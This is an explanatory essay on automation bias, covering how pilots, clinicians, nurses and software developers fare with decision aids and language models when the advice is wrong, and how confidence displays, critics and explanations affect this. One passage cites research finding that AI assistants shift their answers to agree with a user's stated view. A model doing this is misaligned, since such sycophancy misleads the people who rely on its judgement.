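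Judging first doesn't fully protect people from a computer's wrong advice, even if they are specialists. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (2025), Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in images, before and after seeing an AI's advice. The advice improved the estimates overall, but the researchers measured a 7% rate of automation bias, in which wrong advice overturned an estimate that had been right. Time pressure did not increase this rate, though it seemed to make the resulting errors worse.

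Other studies suggest that making people more independent of the computer may also reduce how much it helps them. For *Who Goes First?* (2022), Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues had 19 veterinary radiologists look for abnormalities in X-rays with an AI tool. When the radiologists had to record a provisional answer before seeing the AI's answer, they were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to want a colleague's second opinion. Perhaps they felt committed to the answer they had already given. The extra step did not make them slower.

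*Rams, hounds and white boxes* (2023) found in two studies that people made more accurate diagnoses when they saw the AI's answer from the start than when they answered first. The participants were 12 radiologists, who read knee scans, and 44 people of varying expertise, who read electrocardiograms.

The most relevant recent trial in medicine found no clear difference. Everett and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned 70 clinicians to diagnose written cases with ordinary reference sources or with a specially designed chatbot. With the chatbot, either the AI or the clinician gave an opinion first, and the AI then wrote a summary of where the two opinions agreed and disagreed.

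| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Clinician with ordinary resources | 75% |
| AI gives its opinion first | 85% |
| Clinician gives an opinion first | 82% |
| AI alone | 90% |

Both ways of using the chatbot beat ordinary resources, but the three-point gap between them was not statistically significant. The result doesn't show whether order matters when the AI is wrong, because the AI did well on these cases and clinicians had little bad advice to resist. Both groups also received the written comparison, which may have prompted the group that saw the AI first to reconsider.

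### When does it pay to go first?

These results look less contradictory once we separate the cases where following the AI helps from those where it hurts. Following it helps when the person would be wrong alone and the AI is right, and hurts when the person would be right alone and the AI is wrong. If answering first makes people less willing to follow the AI in both kinds of case, the net effect of answering first depends on which kind is more common.

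Suppose that people alone are right 75% of the time, the AI is right 90% of the time, and their errors are unrelated. The AI could then help in 22.5% of cases (0.25 × 0.90) and mislead in 7.5% (0.75 × 0.10). If answering first makes people 20 percentage points less likely to follow the AI in both, they lose 4.5 correct answers in every hundred cases and save 1.5. They end up three worse, even though they are better protected against bad advice. (This leaves out cases where both are wrong in different ways.)

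If the AI is right only half the time, the same reluctance to follow it adds five correct answers per hundred instead of losing some, because the AI can help in 12.5% of cases and mislead in 37.5%. A brittle system may be in the first situation on most days and in the second on a few, so the choice depends, as it did with the flight-planning tool, on how often misleading cases occur and how much harm they do.

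Ideally, answering first would lead people to reject bad advice and still accept good advice. But the veterinary radiologists were less likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong. In Woods's terms, this looks more like a stricter response criterion than greater sensitivity. AIDA may have done better because it told technologists what was wrong with a particular step, which gave them much more to check than an answer that merely differed from their own.

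A critic has to read the user's answer, so a large language model in this role may also fail to object when the user is wrong. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found that AI assistants often shift their answers to agree with a user's stated view. To avoid this, the model could record its own answer before it sees the user's, but that would make it a differential critic, which objects to correct answers whenever its own is wrong.

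### What it costs

Critiquing saves less work than automation. In the antibody example, the assistant could eliminate dozens of possibilities at once, while someone using the critic has to go through them herself. This is the duplication of effort that Woods called wasteful. The extra work may be worth it for blood transfusions, but busy people will be tempted to skip it.

Breast screening in the United States shows how this might happen. From around 2000, many radiologists used software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms. They were supposed to read the images before turning on the marks. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) compared about 496,000 mammograms read with this software to 130,000 read without it. Radiologists detected 85.3% of cancers with the software and 87.3% without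 it, and were about equally good at recognising healthy breasts. The study was not randomised, and it did not record whether each radiologist read the images first. But it suggests that telling people to work first and then showing them a computer's comments can fail to help in ordinary practice.

Too many false alarms could be one reason. If users rarely make mistakes, most of even an accurate critic's comments will be wrong. Suppose a technologist makes 20 errors in 1,000 steps. A critic that catches 90% of errors and flags 5% of correct steps will produce 18 justified comments and 49 unjustified ones. She will soon learn that nearly three-quarters of the comments are wrong, and she may start dismissing them unread. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review by van der Sijs, Aarts and colleagues (2006), found that doctors similarly overrode between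 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, though many of those decisions were probably sound.

Comments can also be correct in general but useless to the person reading them. An early kitchen-design program from Fischer and colleagues often gave irrelevant advice because its only built-in goal was a good kitchen. In its successor, HYDRA, designers could describe the particular family they were working for. In the group's example, a designer puts a dishwasher to the right of the sink, and the critic recommends moving it to the left because the cook is left-handed. He then remembers that the family plans to sell the house and sets the program to consider resale value. It advises him to put the dishwasher back on the right, because most buyers are right-handed. More information about the user's goals makes the comments more relevant, but someone has to enter it and keep it up to date.

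Criticism can also interrupt the user's work. Fischer and colleagues found that critics that commented immediately could break a designer's concentration, especially when the comment concerned a detail and the designer was thinking about the overall plan. Critics that waited for the user to call them avoided this, but their advice often came too late. As a compromise, the group proposed letting users control when the critic intervened, though a user who is confidently making a mistake has little reason to turn it on.

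A critic also needs something to criticise, so it can't help someone who has no idea how to begin. *The transfusion medicine tutor* (1996) describes an expert system for teaching antibody identification to medical technology students, who were in that position. None of the 15 students solved the case they got before the lessons. After an instructor had taught them with the program, 87% to 93% of them solved the later cases, while a control group improved by 20%. The instructor could show them how to begin, but it is unknown how much of the improvement came from the instructor and how much from the program.

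## Can a display show where the computer's competence ends?

A critic leaves most of the work to the person. A designer who wants the computer to keep suggesting answers can instead change what the screen shows beside them to help users notice poor ones. In one simulator experiment, pilots stalled less often when a display kept them updated on an aid's confidence in its advice. But in recent experiments, explanations mostly made people no better at rejecting wrong advice from AI. No display can show a weakness that the system cannot compute.

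### More than one route on the map

Layton and colleagues proposed several changes to the flight-planning tool after seeing what pilots did with its poor eastern route to San Antonio. They didn't test any of them.

One idea was to show the best route of each class, such as the best way north of a storm and the best way south of it. The pilot would then have to look at the weather around both routes to choose between them. Layton and colleagues hoped this would prompt him to ask which route was better if the forecast was wrong.

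The San Antonio case gives some reason to doubt the proposal, because most of the pilots in the automatic group who went east had already compared that route with another. The proposal might still have helped pilot A9, who had only his own western sketch to compare with the computer's route. The computer could find a western route with no more than light turbulence, which would have given him a fairer comparison.

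Someone also has to decide what counts as a class. One line of storms gives two classes. A route can pass each storm on either side, so five scattered storms allow up to 32, and the designer has to pick a few to display. Layton and colleagues warned that people might fixate on the set they were shown. They could then overlook a better route that the computer had also missed, or fail to notice that one of its suggestions was poor.

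How a display presents the options also affects which one people choose. *Engineering visual displays to influence choice in automated decision support systems* (2018), a dissertation on route displays, found that making one attribute of the routes more prominent raised the share of people choosing the recommended route by up to 15%. The added prominence also led more people to choose the recommended route when it was worse than the alternatives.

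Related designs have had encouraging results in medicine, but the studies are tiny. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes one with ten participants, in which diagnoses were more accurate when the computer presented evidence both for and against a diagnosis than when it gave the usual single prediction. In another, with sixteen participants, showing similar cases improved accuracy, particularly among specialists. The review suggests that these designs work by making clinicians compare alternatives, which is what Layton and colleagues wanted pilots to do.

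Their second proposal was to let the pilot set a limit and have the computer hide or dim every stretch of jet route that broke it. He would still build the route himself, and so look closely at each leg as the sketchers did, but he would have fewer legs to consider.

Pruning is elimination by aspects done by the computer, so it has the same weakness as the pilots' own reasoning in the San Antonio case. A turbulence limit would have dimmed parts of the western route and left the gap between the two severe storms looking acceptable. A limit on distance from storms would have dimmed the gap, but only if a designer had thought to offer one. Dimming seems safer than hiding, since the pilot can still see a leg that narrowly fails a limit.

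The third proposal was a warning when a route passed too close to a developing hazard. This looks the most promising for the San Antonio case, because it would prompt the pilots to consider the question they had not asked. The program could measure the distance to the hazard and compare it with a threshold, without having to predict how a thunderstorm grows.

The threshold for a warning is hard to choose. The computer's route from Portland also passed fairly close to forecast storms, but the experimenters considered it reasonable. A warning sensitive enough to catch the bad route might also go off for the good one, and pilots would learn to ignore it. Layton and colleagues also suggested that the computer could withhold a route that was too close to a hazard. This would remove the temptation to accept the route, but on a day with widespread storms, when searching by hand is hardest, the pilot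 might get no suggestion.

### Naming the problem or commanding a response

An aid can also show the user what is wrong without recommending a response. This is called a status display, whereas a command display shows the user what to do. Nadine Sarter, who had studied the Boeing 737 pilots, and a colleague compared the two in an experiment on aircraft icing.

Ice can stall an aircraft's wings or its tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the back. A pilot recovers from a wing stall by lowering the nose and adding power. When the tailplane stalls, the nose pitches down on its own, and the pilot has to pull back and retract the flaps. If the pilot confuses the two, a recoverable stall can become a crash.

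Pilots have few ways to tell whether ice has formed on their aircraft. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93% of 386 regional airline pilots said they relied mainly on looking for ice, though they can't always see the tailplane. The research programme's goal was an aid that would infer the ice from its effect on how the aircraft flew.

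Sarter and Schroeder (2001), in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, tested such an aid with 27 pilots. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that showed how to respond. Each pilot flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, which reproduced the shaking that ice causes. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tailplane ice and four had none. The aid's information was right 70% of the time.

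Both displays helped pilots when the aid was right, but when it was wrong, pilots with either display did worse than pilots with no aid. The drop in performance was particularly large with the command display and in unfamiliar icing conditions. This is direct evidence of overreliance, and much clearer than the flight-planning result.

Bragg and colleagues charted how often pilots stalled. The rate was 30% without the aid, 18% with accurate information and 89% with inaccurate information. They don't say whether the chart covers one display or both, and 88.89%, the exact figure, is eight-ninths, so it could rest on very few approaches. If we take the rates at face value, we can work out how reliable the aid would have to be. With reliability r, the expected stall rate is

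18r + 89(1 − r).

When the aid is right 70% of the time, as in the experiment, the rate is 39%, so the pilots would have been better off without it. The aid starts to help when it is right about 83% of the time, and at 95% it lowers the rate to about 22%. An aid can be right far more often than it is wrong and still do harm, because here a wrong answer raises the rate about five times as much as a right answer lowers it.

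A pilot with a status display still has to work out what to do about "ice on the tailplane", and that step may give him a chance to notice that the diagnosis doesn't match what he feels through the controls. A command display removes the step and may remove that chance too. This fits the steeper trade-off that the automation meta-analysis found once machines helped to choose the action, though nine pilots per group is a small basis for a general rule.

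Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. Bragg and colleagues were less categorical, arguing that if an aircraft is already stalling, an immediate response may be worth the risk that it is sometimes wrong. A status display makes more sense when the pilot has time to think or a wrong action would be disastrous. But a status display can also be wrong, and the pilot can't tell from the display when it is.

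### A confidence figure for each case

A pilot who knows that an aid is right 70% of the time still can't tell whether it is right at a given moment. McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested a display that addressed this problem. Their icing aid was based on a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a moving simulator. All of them knew the aid's overall reliability, and half also saw its current confidence and how that had changed over time.

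The pilots who saw updated confidence information had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice, and they estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it wasn't working. I find this last result the most interesting because it suggests that the display, besides helping pilots decide whether to accept the advice, may have kept them open to revising the diagnosis after they had acted on it.

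The experiment shows that a changing confidence figure is better than a single overall one. It had no group without an aid, so it does not show that pilots using the changing figure did better than they would have alone.

Suppose the aid is right in 95% of the cases where it reports high confidence and 45% of the cases where it reports low confidence, and the two are equally common. Its overall reliability is then 70%. A pilot who is right 60% of the time on his own, and knows only the overall figure, does best by always following the aid, and is right 70% of the time. If he can see its confidence, he can follow it when confidence is high and use his own judgement when it is low, which raises his accuracy to 77.5%.

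That gain disappears if the pilot is also right only 45% of the time in the cases where the aid has low confidence. An accurate warning that the computer is unreliable helps only if the person can do better than the computer in those cases. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which people accepted high-confidence recommendations more often than low-confidence ones, but their decisions got no better because they struggled with the same cases as the AI.

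### Why a system can't report what it leaves out

A confidence display also needs a score that falls when the advice gets worse. The flight planner could not have produced such a score for San Antonio.

Suppose the designers had programmed the computer to calculate the probability that a route would meet a storm. A reasonable method is to assume that the error in the forecast position of the storm's edge is normally distributed, with a standard deviation of σ miles. The probability that the storm reaches a route d miles away is then Φ(−d/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If σ is 10 miles, a route that clears the forecast storm by five miles has a 31% chance of meeting it, while a route that clears it by a hundred miles has almost no chance.

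The planner treated the forecast as certain, which amounts to setting σ to zero. The formula then gives a probability of zero for both routes. A display connected to this program would have shown complete confidence in the eastern route, which might have reassured a pilot who was unsure about it.

Giving the program a realistic σ would fix this fault, but it would not account for the possibility that the two storms would grow and join, because σ measures error in the position of a storm's edge, not the chance that a new storm will fill the gap. The designers could add that possibility too, but they would still miss others. A program's computed confidence is the probability that its answer is right if its assumptions hold, so the figure on the screen can stay the same when they don't.

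One might expect a system that learns from data to do better, since nobody has to list its assumptions. But it has a similar problem. Imagine a network that classifies an aircraft's behaviour as no ice, wing ice or tailplane ice. It calculates a score z for each label, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = e^(zᵢ) / (e^(z₁) + e^(z₂) + e^(z₃)).

If the scores are 1, 6 and 0, the network assigns wing ice a probability of 99%. The three probabilities must add up to 100%, so the formula cannot show that the input resembles nothing in the training data.

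Bragg and colleagues worried about a real case of this sort. Some atmospheric waves, 8 to 24 kilometres long, push an aircraft down in a way that can look like the loss of performance from ice. If a network had been trained only on ice in calm air, such a wave might produce a high score for wing ice, and so high confidence in the wrong answer. The researchers thought differences in how the aircraft responded to its controls might help tell the two apart, but they could suggest this only because they already knew about the waves.

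Even on familiar inputs, the probabilities can be wrong. A system is well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) cites research showing that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated, and that many of their most confident answers are wrong. A common fix is to divide all the scores by a constant chosen using test cases. Dividing by 2.5 would cut the 99% in the icing example to about 82%. But the division lowers confidence for ordinary ice just as it does for the atmospheric wave, so the pilot still can't tell which one he is facing.

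Routine use can produce input that is unfamiliar to a model. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, describes an experiment by Edström and colleagues in which 20 operators used an AI tool while scanning the same five patients with ultrasound. The tool's accuracy ranged from 40% to 100% depending on the operator. The angle, pressure and focus all change the image that the model receives. These percentages are rough because there were only five patients, but an operator can learn little from such a tool's published accuracy about how well it will read the image they have just taken.

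The review recommends checking the quality of each scan and having the system abstain when it receives an input it can't handle. A separate check has an advantage over a confidence figure because it can detect that an input differs from those on which the system performed well without determining the right answer. Someone still has to choose which differences to measure, so this check will also miss some problems, though perhaps not the same ones the model misses.

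### Do explanations help people reject wrong advice?

In *Making Brittle Technologies Useful*, Smith, Miller and colleagues (2017) set three questions for a conference panel that included Sarter and Mosier. All three were still worth asking more than twenty years after the flight-planning experiment: what researchers knew about how a system's design affects people once the technology is outside its competence envelope, what guidance designers could use, and what remained to be studied.

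One popular answer to the second question is to display the reasons for the computer's advice. If the reasons are bad, the user should be able to see that the advice is bad too.

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, the study of advice about German listings, tested this directly. Explanations raised the proportion of correct advice that people followed from 69.9% to 74.6%. People overrode 40.0% of the wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be chance. The paper cautions against concluding that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad, because their effect on how often people followed the AI did not differ reliably between the two. In Woods's terms, this looks like a looser criterion rather than greater sensitivity. Results still improved overall because people had been rejecting a lot of good advice.

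Explanations can also make people surer of themselves without making them more accurate. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered alone, then saw the AI's prediction, then saw an explanation. The prediction improved their accuracy but hardly changed their confidence. The explanation raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 with no further gain in accuracy.

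*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) suggests how this might happen. The study tracked where people looked as they considered an AI's changes to a shift plan. When the screen showed explanations, they spent more time looking at those and less at the plan itself. They said they liked the explanations but accepted about as many suggestions as before. The paper's interpretation is that people were reassured by the explanations and did not examine them as evidence.

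The content of the explanation makes some difference. In earlier fact-checking studies, the AI gave fluent summaries, and some people followed them to wrong conclusions. *Show me the evidence* (2026) instead tested explanations that picked out relevant passages from the evidence and described how they supported the AI's verdict on a factual claim. These explanations did not increase overreliance, but they did not reduce it either. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), which appears to report the same experiment, found no difference in overreliance between people who had explanations and people who had none, although participants rated the explanations as more helpful than no explanation.

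Wrong explanations may do the most harm when they agree with each other. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) discusses earlier research in which misleading visual cues persuaded people more than errors in text, and the two together doubly misled them. People were more likely to question the AI when the visual cues and the text conflicted, so designers have a reason not to hide disagreement between parts of a system. However, an explanation and an answer that come from the same model will often share the same mistake, as happened with the flight planner's turbulence check.

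Across studies, people can tell good AI advice from bad, but not very well. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) found that participants switched to the AI's answer 48% of the time when it was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong. That is a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.36. A score of 0 means no ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, and a score of 1 would mean, for example, switching 69% of the time when the AI was right and 31% when it was wrong. The scoping review *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine* found that the correctness of the AI and clinicians' attitudes towards it had the most consistent effects. Researchers had also often studied explainability, but its effects were less consistent.

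AI, Take the Wheel cites a hopeful finding, that explanations revealing where and why an AI might fail improve people's decisions about when to rely on it. But producing such an explanation requires knowing where the AI's weak point is.

### Stated doubt

A chatbot can express doubt in words, and this affects how people treat its answers. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) describes two earlier studies of such phrases. In one, cues such as "I'm not sure" made people more likely to check the answer themselves. In the other, doubt expressed in the first person reduced people's reliance on wrong answers.

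A designer wants people to reject the computer's wrong answers and still accept its right ones. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* discusses a study in which hedging made people less confident and less likely to accept the AI's answers, but no more accurate, presumably because they became warier of good answers too. A hedge that appears on every answer can only change how readily people accept answers in general (their criterion). To help them tell right answers from wrong ones (their sensitivity), it has to appear mostly on the wrong ones, which again requires the computer's confidence to be well calibrated.

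More detailed displays can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), a large experiment with a language model, compared ways of marking uncertainty. Marking it on individual tokens, the words or pieces of words that the model produces, made people agree with the AI more often without making them better at finding errors, perhaps because they assumed the unmarked words were correct. Marking it on the relations between parts of an answer led people to click on fewer links and do fewer web searches. They apparently relied on these markings instead of outside evidence, which is a form of automation bias.

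People also learn from experience, which can outweigh what the screen shows them. Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration cites work by Rechkemmer and Yin, who found that an AI's stated confidence influenced whether people believed it was right, but that the accuracy they had observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers. Users of a brittle system may see months of good answers before the first misleading case, so they will have learned to trust it by the time a low confidence figure matters most.

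## Do people using today's AI do worse when it is wrong?

They mostly do. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested 46 physicians on questions about skin disease, first alone and then with an AI's answer. By the paper's counts, their accuracy on the questions the AI got wrong fell from 52% to 34%. But the AI was wrong on only an eighth of the questions, and the physicians improved so much on the rest that their overall accuracy rose by nearly twelve percentage points.

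So a tool can be well worth having and still mislead its users the way the flight planner did. But the errors tools make have changed a lot since the 1990s.

### Brittleness without written rules

The flight planner's designers knew that it treated the forecast as certain, so they could work out in advance what sort of weather would produce a poor route. Most AI today learns from examples. A large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, is trained by adjusting billions of numbers until it is good at predicting the next piece of a text. Nobody writes down the rules it follows, so its developers can't use them to work out where its competence envelope ends. They have to test it, and the tests tell them only about the kinds of cases they try.

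A language model's wrong answers are also as fluent as its right ones, whereas a rule-based program working outside its subject would often stop or ask an absurd question. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), several studies found that people take the fluent style of ChatGPT's answers, or the presence of citations, as a sign of accuracy. Experienced software developers also take shortcuts when they supervise coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run programs with little help. Some assume that the agent will follow its plan, and that code is correct if it passes its tests.

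*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested this kind of supervision with 36 people. They did programming tasks with an agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes failed visibly and sometimes left a hidden defect. People often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some made only generic checks, much like pilot A9's check for turbulence on the way to San Antonio, and never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Others had the evidence but misread it.

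Researchers have trouble finding cases where a learned model's answer would mislead people, because they can't predict those cases from the model's design. They can run the model on many cases and keep some that it got wrong. These errors are real, but they often fall on cases that people also find hard. Researchers can also write errors into the AI's answers. They can then put an error in any case, including one that most professionals would get right alone, but an invented error may be easier or harder to spot than one the model made.

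### Nurses with a patient-monitoring aid

David Woods urged designers to judge their machines by joint performance, and forty years later he was still measuring it. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assess ten patients each, using tools that predicted which patients were about to have an emergency.

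Participants acted as nurses monitoring patients remotely. The patients were past cases from intensive care. For each one, participants saw age and other details, vital signs and laboratory results, then rated their concern from 0 to 10. A good assessment meant high concern for patients who went on to have an emergency and low concern for the others. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), most of the students were undergraduates, and their clinical training varied.

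The researchers built two kinds of AI support. One was a prediction, shown as a red bar with the percentage chance that the patient would need emergency care. The other was annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition. Participants worked with neither, one, or both. The condition with neither provided an unaided baseline, which many trials lack. The algorithm's performance on the ten cases ranged from strong to mediocre to badly misleading.

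All three forms of support improved assessments where the algorithm was most correct and worsened them where it was most misleading. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better with the most correct predictions and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones, according to the researchers' article for general readers, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

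The percentages appear to describe changes in the gap between nurses' concern for emergencies and their concern for stable patients, which would explain how nurses can do 120% worse. Suppose that, without AI, nurses rate their concern at 7 on average for emergencies and 3 for stable patients, a gap of 4 points. If they do 60% better, the gap grows to 6.4 points. If they do 100% worse, the gap disappears and their ratings are useless for telling the patients apart. At 120% worse, they are slightly more worried about the stable patients. This fits the researchers' description of nurses who, when the predictions were misleading, consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse.

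The harm was nearly twice as large as the benefit, but this comparison is little help in deciding whether a hospital should use such a tool. The algorithm did poorly on some patients whom nurses assessed easily on their own. Where people already do well, advice can't improve their ratings much but can make them much worse. The two ranges also come from the extremes of the algorithm's performance, and a hospital would need to know how common each extreme is on its own wards.

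Those easy patients also show that a learned model can do badly on cases that people find easy. A dispatcher might guess that a route planner would have trouble with scattered summer storms, because people do. But a nurse who finds a patient straightforward has no reason to suspect that the algorithm will do badly on that patient. A misleading prediction eliminated the nurses' advantage, even though nurses and algorithm should have worked well together, since each did well where the other was weak.

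Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even where the annotated data did not support the prediction. Annotations alone had a similar but weaker effect. Follow-up analyses suggested that participants couldn't reliably tell when the prediction was wrong. The researchers thought the prediction had changed how participants assessed the patient, not that participants had been lazy or had decided to leave the judgement to the AI. Layton and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about pilots.

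The study included only twelve licensed nurses, too few to show how experienced staff respond, although the analysis allowed for differences in clinical experience. The students took part through a course activity and were not treating real patients. The researchers also built the tools for the study, so the results may not carry over to a product that nurses have used for a year. Only ten patients covered the whole range of AI performance, from strong to misleading. The large number of participants gives a precise estimate of how people respond to these ten patients, but doesn't make the ten more representative of patients in general.

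### Physicians with a language model

Chanda and colleagues studied their system CORA, a newer kind of AI that searches clinical guidelines and a dermatology textbook for passages about a question, checks whether it has found enough, and searches again if it hasn't. It then answers and cites the passages it used. Hospitals hope that citations will let doctors check the answer. The researchers built this version on Llama-4 Scout, a model that a clinic could run on its own computers, which matters for confidential patient data.

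Each physician answered sixteen multiple-choice questions. For each question, they chose an answer alone, saw CORA's answer with its citations, judged whether each cited passage supported that answer, and then kept or changed their own answer. Nobody told them whether they or CORA had been right. The table splits their 736 decisions by whether CORA was right, using the paper's counts.

| | CORA right (644 decisions) | CORA wrong (92 decisions) |
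|---|---|---|
| Physicians correct alone | 73% | 52% |
| Physicians correct after seeing CORA's answer | 90% | 34% |

Physicians' initial answers were much less accurate on the questions that CORA got wrong, so the two did tend to fail together. In 48 of the 92 decisions on those questions, the physician started with the right answer, and in 17 of those 48 the physician abandoned it. In the other 44, the physician and CORA were both wrong at the start, and no physician changed to the right answer.

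The citations strongly influenced whether physicians kept a right answer when CORA gave a wrong one. They kept it 23 times out of 25 when they thought none of the cited passages supported CORA's answer, but only 8 times out of 23 when they thought at least one did. The passages couldn't have established a wrong answer, but they could be about the right disease or drug, and that seems to have been enough to persuade physicians.

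A difference this large is unlikely to be chance, but the citations may not have caused all of it. Physicians judged the passages after seeing CORA's answer, so those who already found the answer convincing might have been more likely both to see support in the passages and to change their minds. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to attach good and bad citations to the same answers at random. Trusting answers that seemed to have support was also reasonable on average, although it misled physicians when CORA was wrong. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where most raters thought a citation supported its answer, and on 66% of the others.

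The study had no control group either, so some physicians may have changed their answers only because they had a second chance. CORA had agreed with six of the 23 right answers that physicians abandoned.

A randomised trial avoids that problem. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in the summer of 2025. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o or ignore them. Half the physicians got the original recommendations, and the other half got a set in which the researchers had put serious errors into three of the six. All the physicians had taken a 20-hour course that included training in how to evaluate an AI's output critically.

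The group with good advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and the group with flawed advice scored 73.3%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the whole difference came from the three flawed cases, physicians lost about 28 points on each. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, so the harm arose even though looking at the advice was optional.

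The trial shows that people do worse with bad advice than with good advice, even when they have learned to be critical of it. It can't show that they do worse with bad advice than with none, because every physician had access to ChatGPT. Chanda and colleagues have an unaided answer for every question but did not use random assignment, so each study partly makes up for the other's weakness.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial, tested a way to reduce the harm. In it, 72 physicians worked on six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half of the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard tests and, for each recommendation, a traffic light with a score averaged from three language models from other companies or model families. These physicians scored 7.6 points higher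 than the rest, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

This is a good sign for warnings that come from outside the system, since ChatGPT's own confidence could not have revealed errors that the researchers added afterwards. But the result may overstate how well the method works. Three other models will probably detect an error that a researcher put into one model's answer. They are less likely to detect an error that they would have made themselves, and language models may make the same errors because they learn from much of the same text.

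### When people came out ahead

Physicians with CORA corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. The balance was similar in two other studies in which specialists answered before and after seeing an AI's opinion. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* asked ear specialists and trainees to make diagnoses from pictures of the inside of the ear. In *Evaluation of large language models for diagnostic impression generation*, radiologists made a diagnosis from the written findings of brain scans, then reconsidered it with help from DeepSeek-R1, a language model.

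| Task | Decisions | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin disease questions | 736 | 110 | 23 |
| Ear images | 1,300 | 384 | 46 |
| Brain scan findings | 500 | 104 | 24 |

In all three, people corrected at least four errors for every right answer they lost. The radiologists went from about 77% correct to 93%. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised study, also found a benefit, though it did not report corrected errors and lost answers separately. Physicians had the correct diagnosis among their top three in an estimated 74.6% of consultations with the AI and 62.3% without it.

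The ear study is evidence against simply being more sceptical of AI advice. When clinicians disagreed with the AI, they ended up right 96% of the time if they took its advice and only 32% of the time if they rejected it. Professors of otology rejected the advice in about a third of disagreements, compared with about a fifth for trainees, but they were right in only 11 of the 26 cases where they did so. Clinicians changed a correct diagnosis to a wrong one in 46 cases. In 33 of these the AI had also given the correct diagnosis, so it can have directly misled them in at most 13.

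Sometimes the gains from correct advice only slightly outweigh the losses from wrong advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* studied more than 200 dermatologists, who each classified 24 images alone and then with AI. Their accuracy rose by 3% where the advice was right and fell by 7% where it was wrong. Overall, it rose from 63% to 65%.

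In a few experiments, AI help improved people's results when the AI was right and did not hurt them when it was wrong. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people checked factual claims on which an AI had low confidence. When they were shown only search results and the evidence the AI had found, their accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% on claims the AI had judged correctly and did not change on claims it had misjudged. Some fuller forms of help did more good when the AI was right but more harm when it was wrong, and left people no more accurate overall. The evidence may have been sound even where the AI's verdict was wrong, which could partly explain why showing it did no harm.

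*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result for 122 questions on which an AI was unsure and was right only 46 times. The paper's "top-2 assistance", which presumably showed people the model's two most likely answers, added 17.4 points when the AI was right and made no significant difference when it was wrong. However, people who directly saw the model's outputs adopted its wrong answers more than half the time.

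Expertise seems to offer some protection. In *AI Knows Best?*, tutors and members of the public judged tutoring decisions with an AI's suggestions, and a control group did so without AI. On the questions the AI got wrong, every group that saw its suggestions made more mistakes than the control group. When shown only the AI's label, tutors got 66% of those questions wrong, compared with 75.5% for the public. The scoping review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found thirteen studies that distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice. Incorrect advice often lowered performance, but experts and more self-confident people were less likely to follow it.

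### Is the pair better than the AI alone?

Woods wanted the person and the machine to do better together than either could alone. By that standard, the results are disappointing. Medical Economics reports that a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found physicians working with AI did no better than the AI alone. The same was true in the CORA study, where the physicians' final accuracy was 82.6% and CORA's was 87.5% on the same decisions, and in the chatbot trial by Everett and colleagues.

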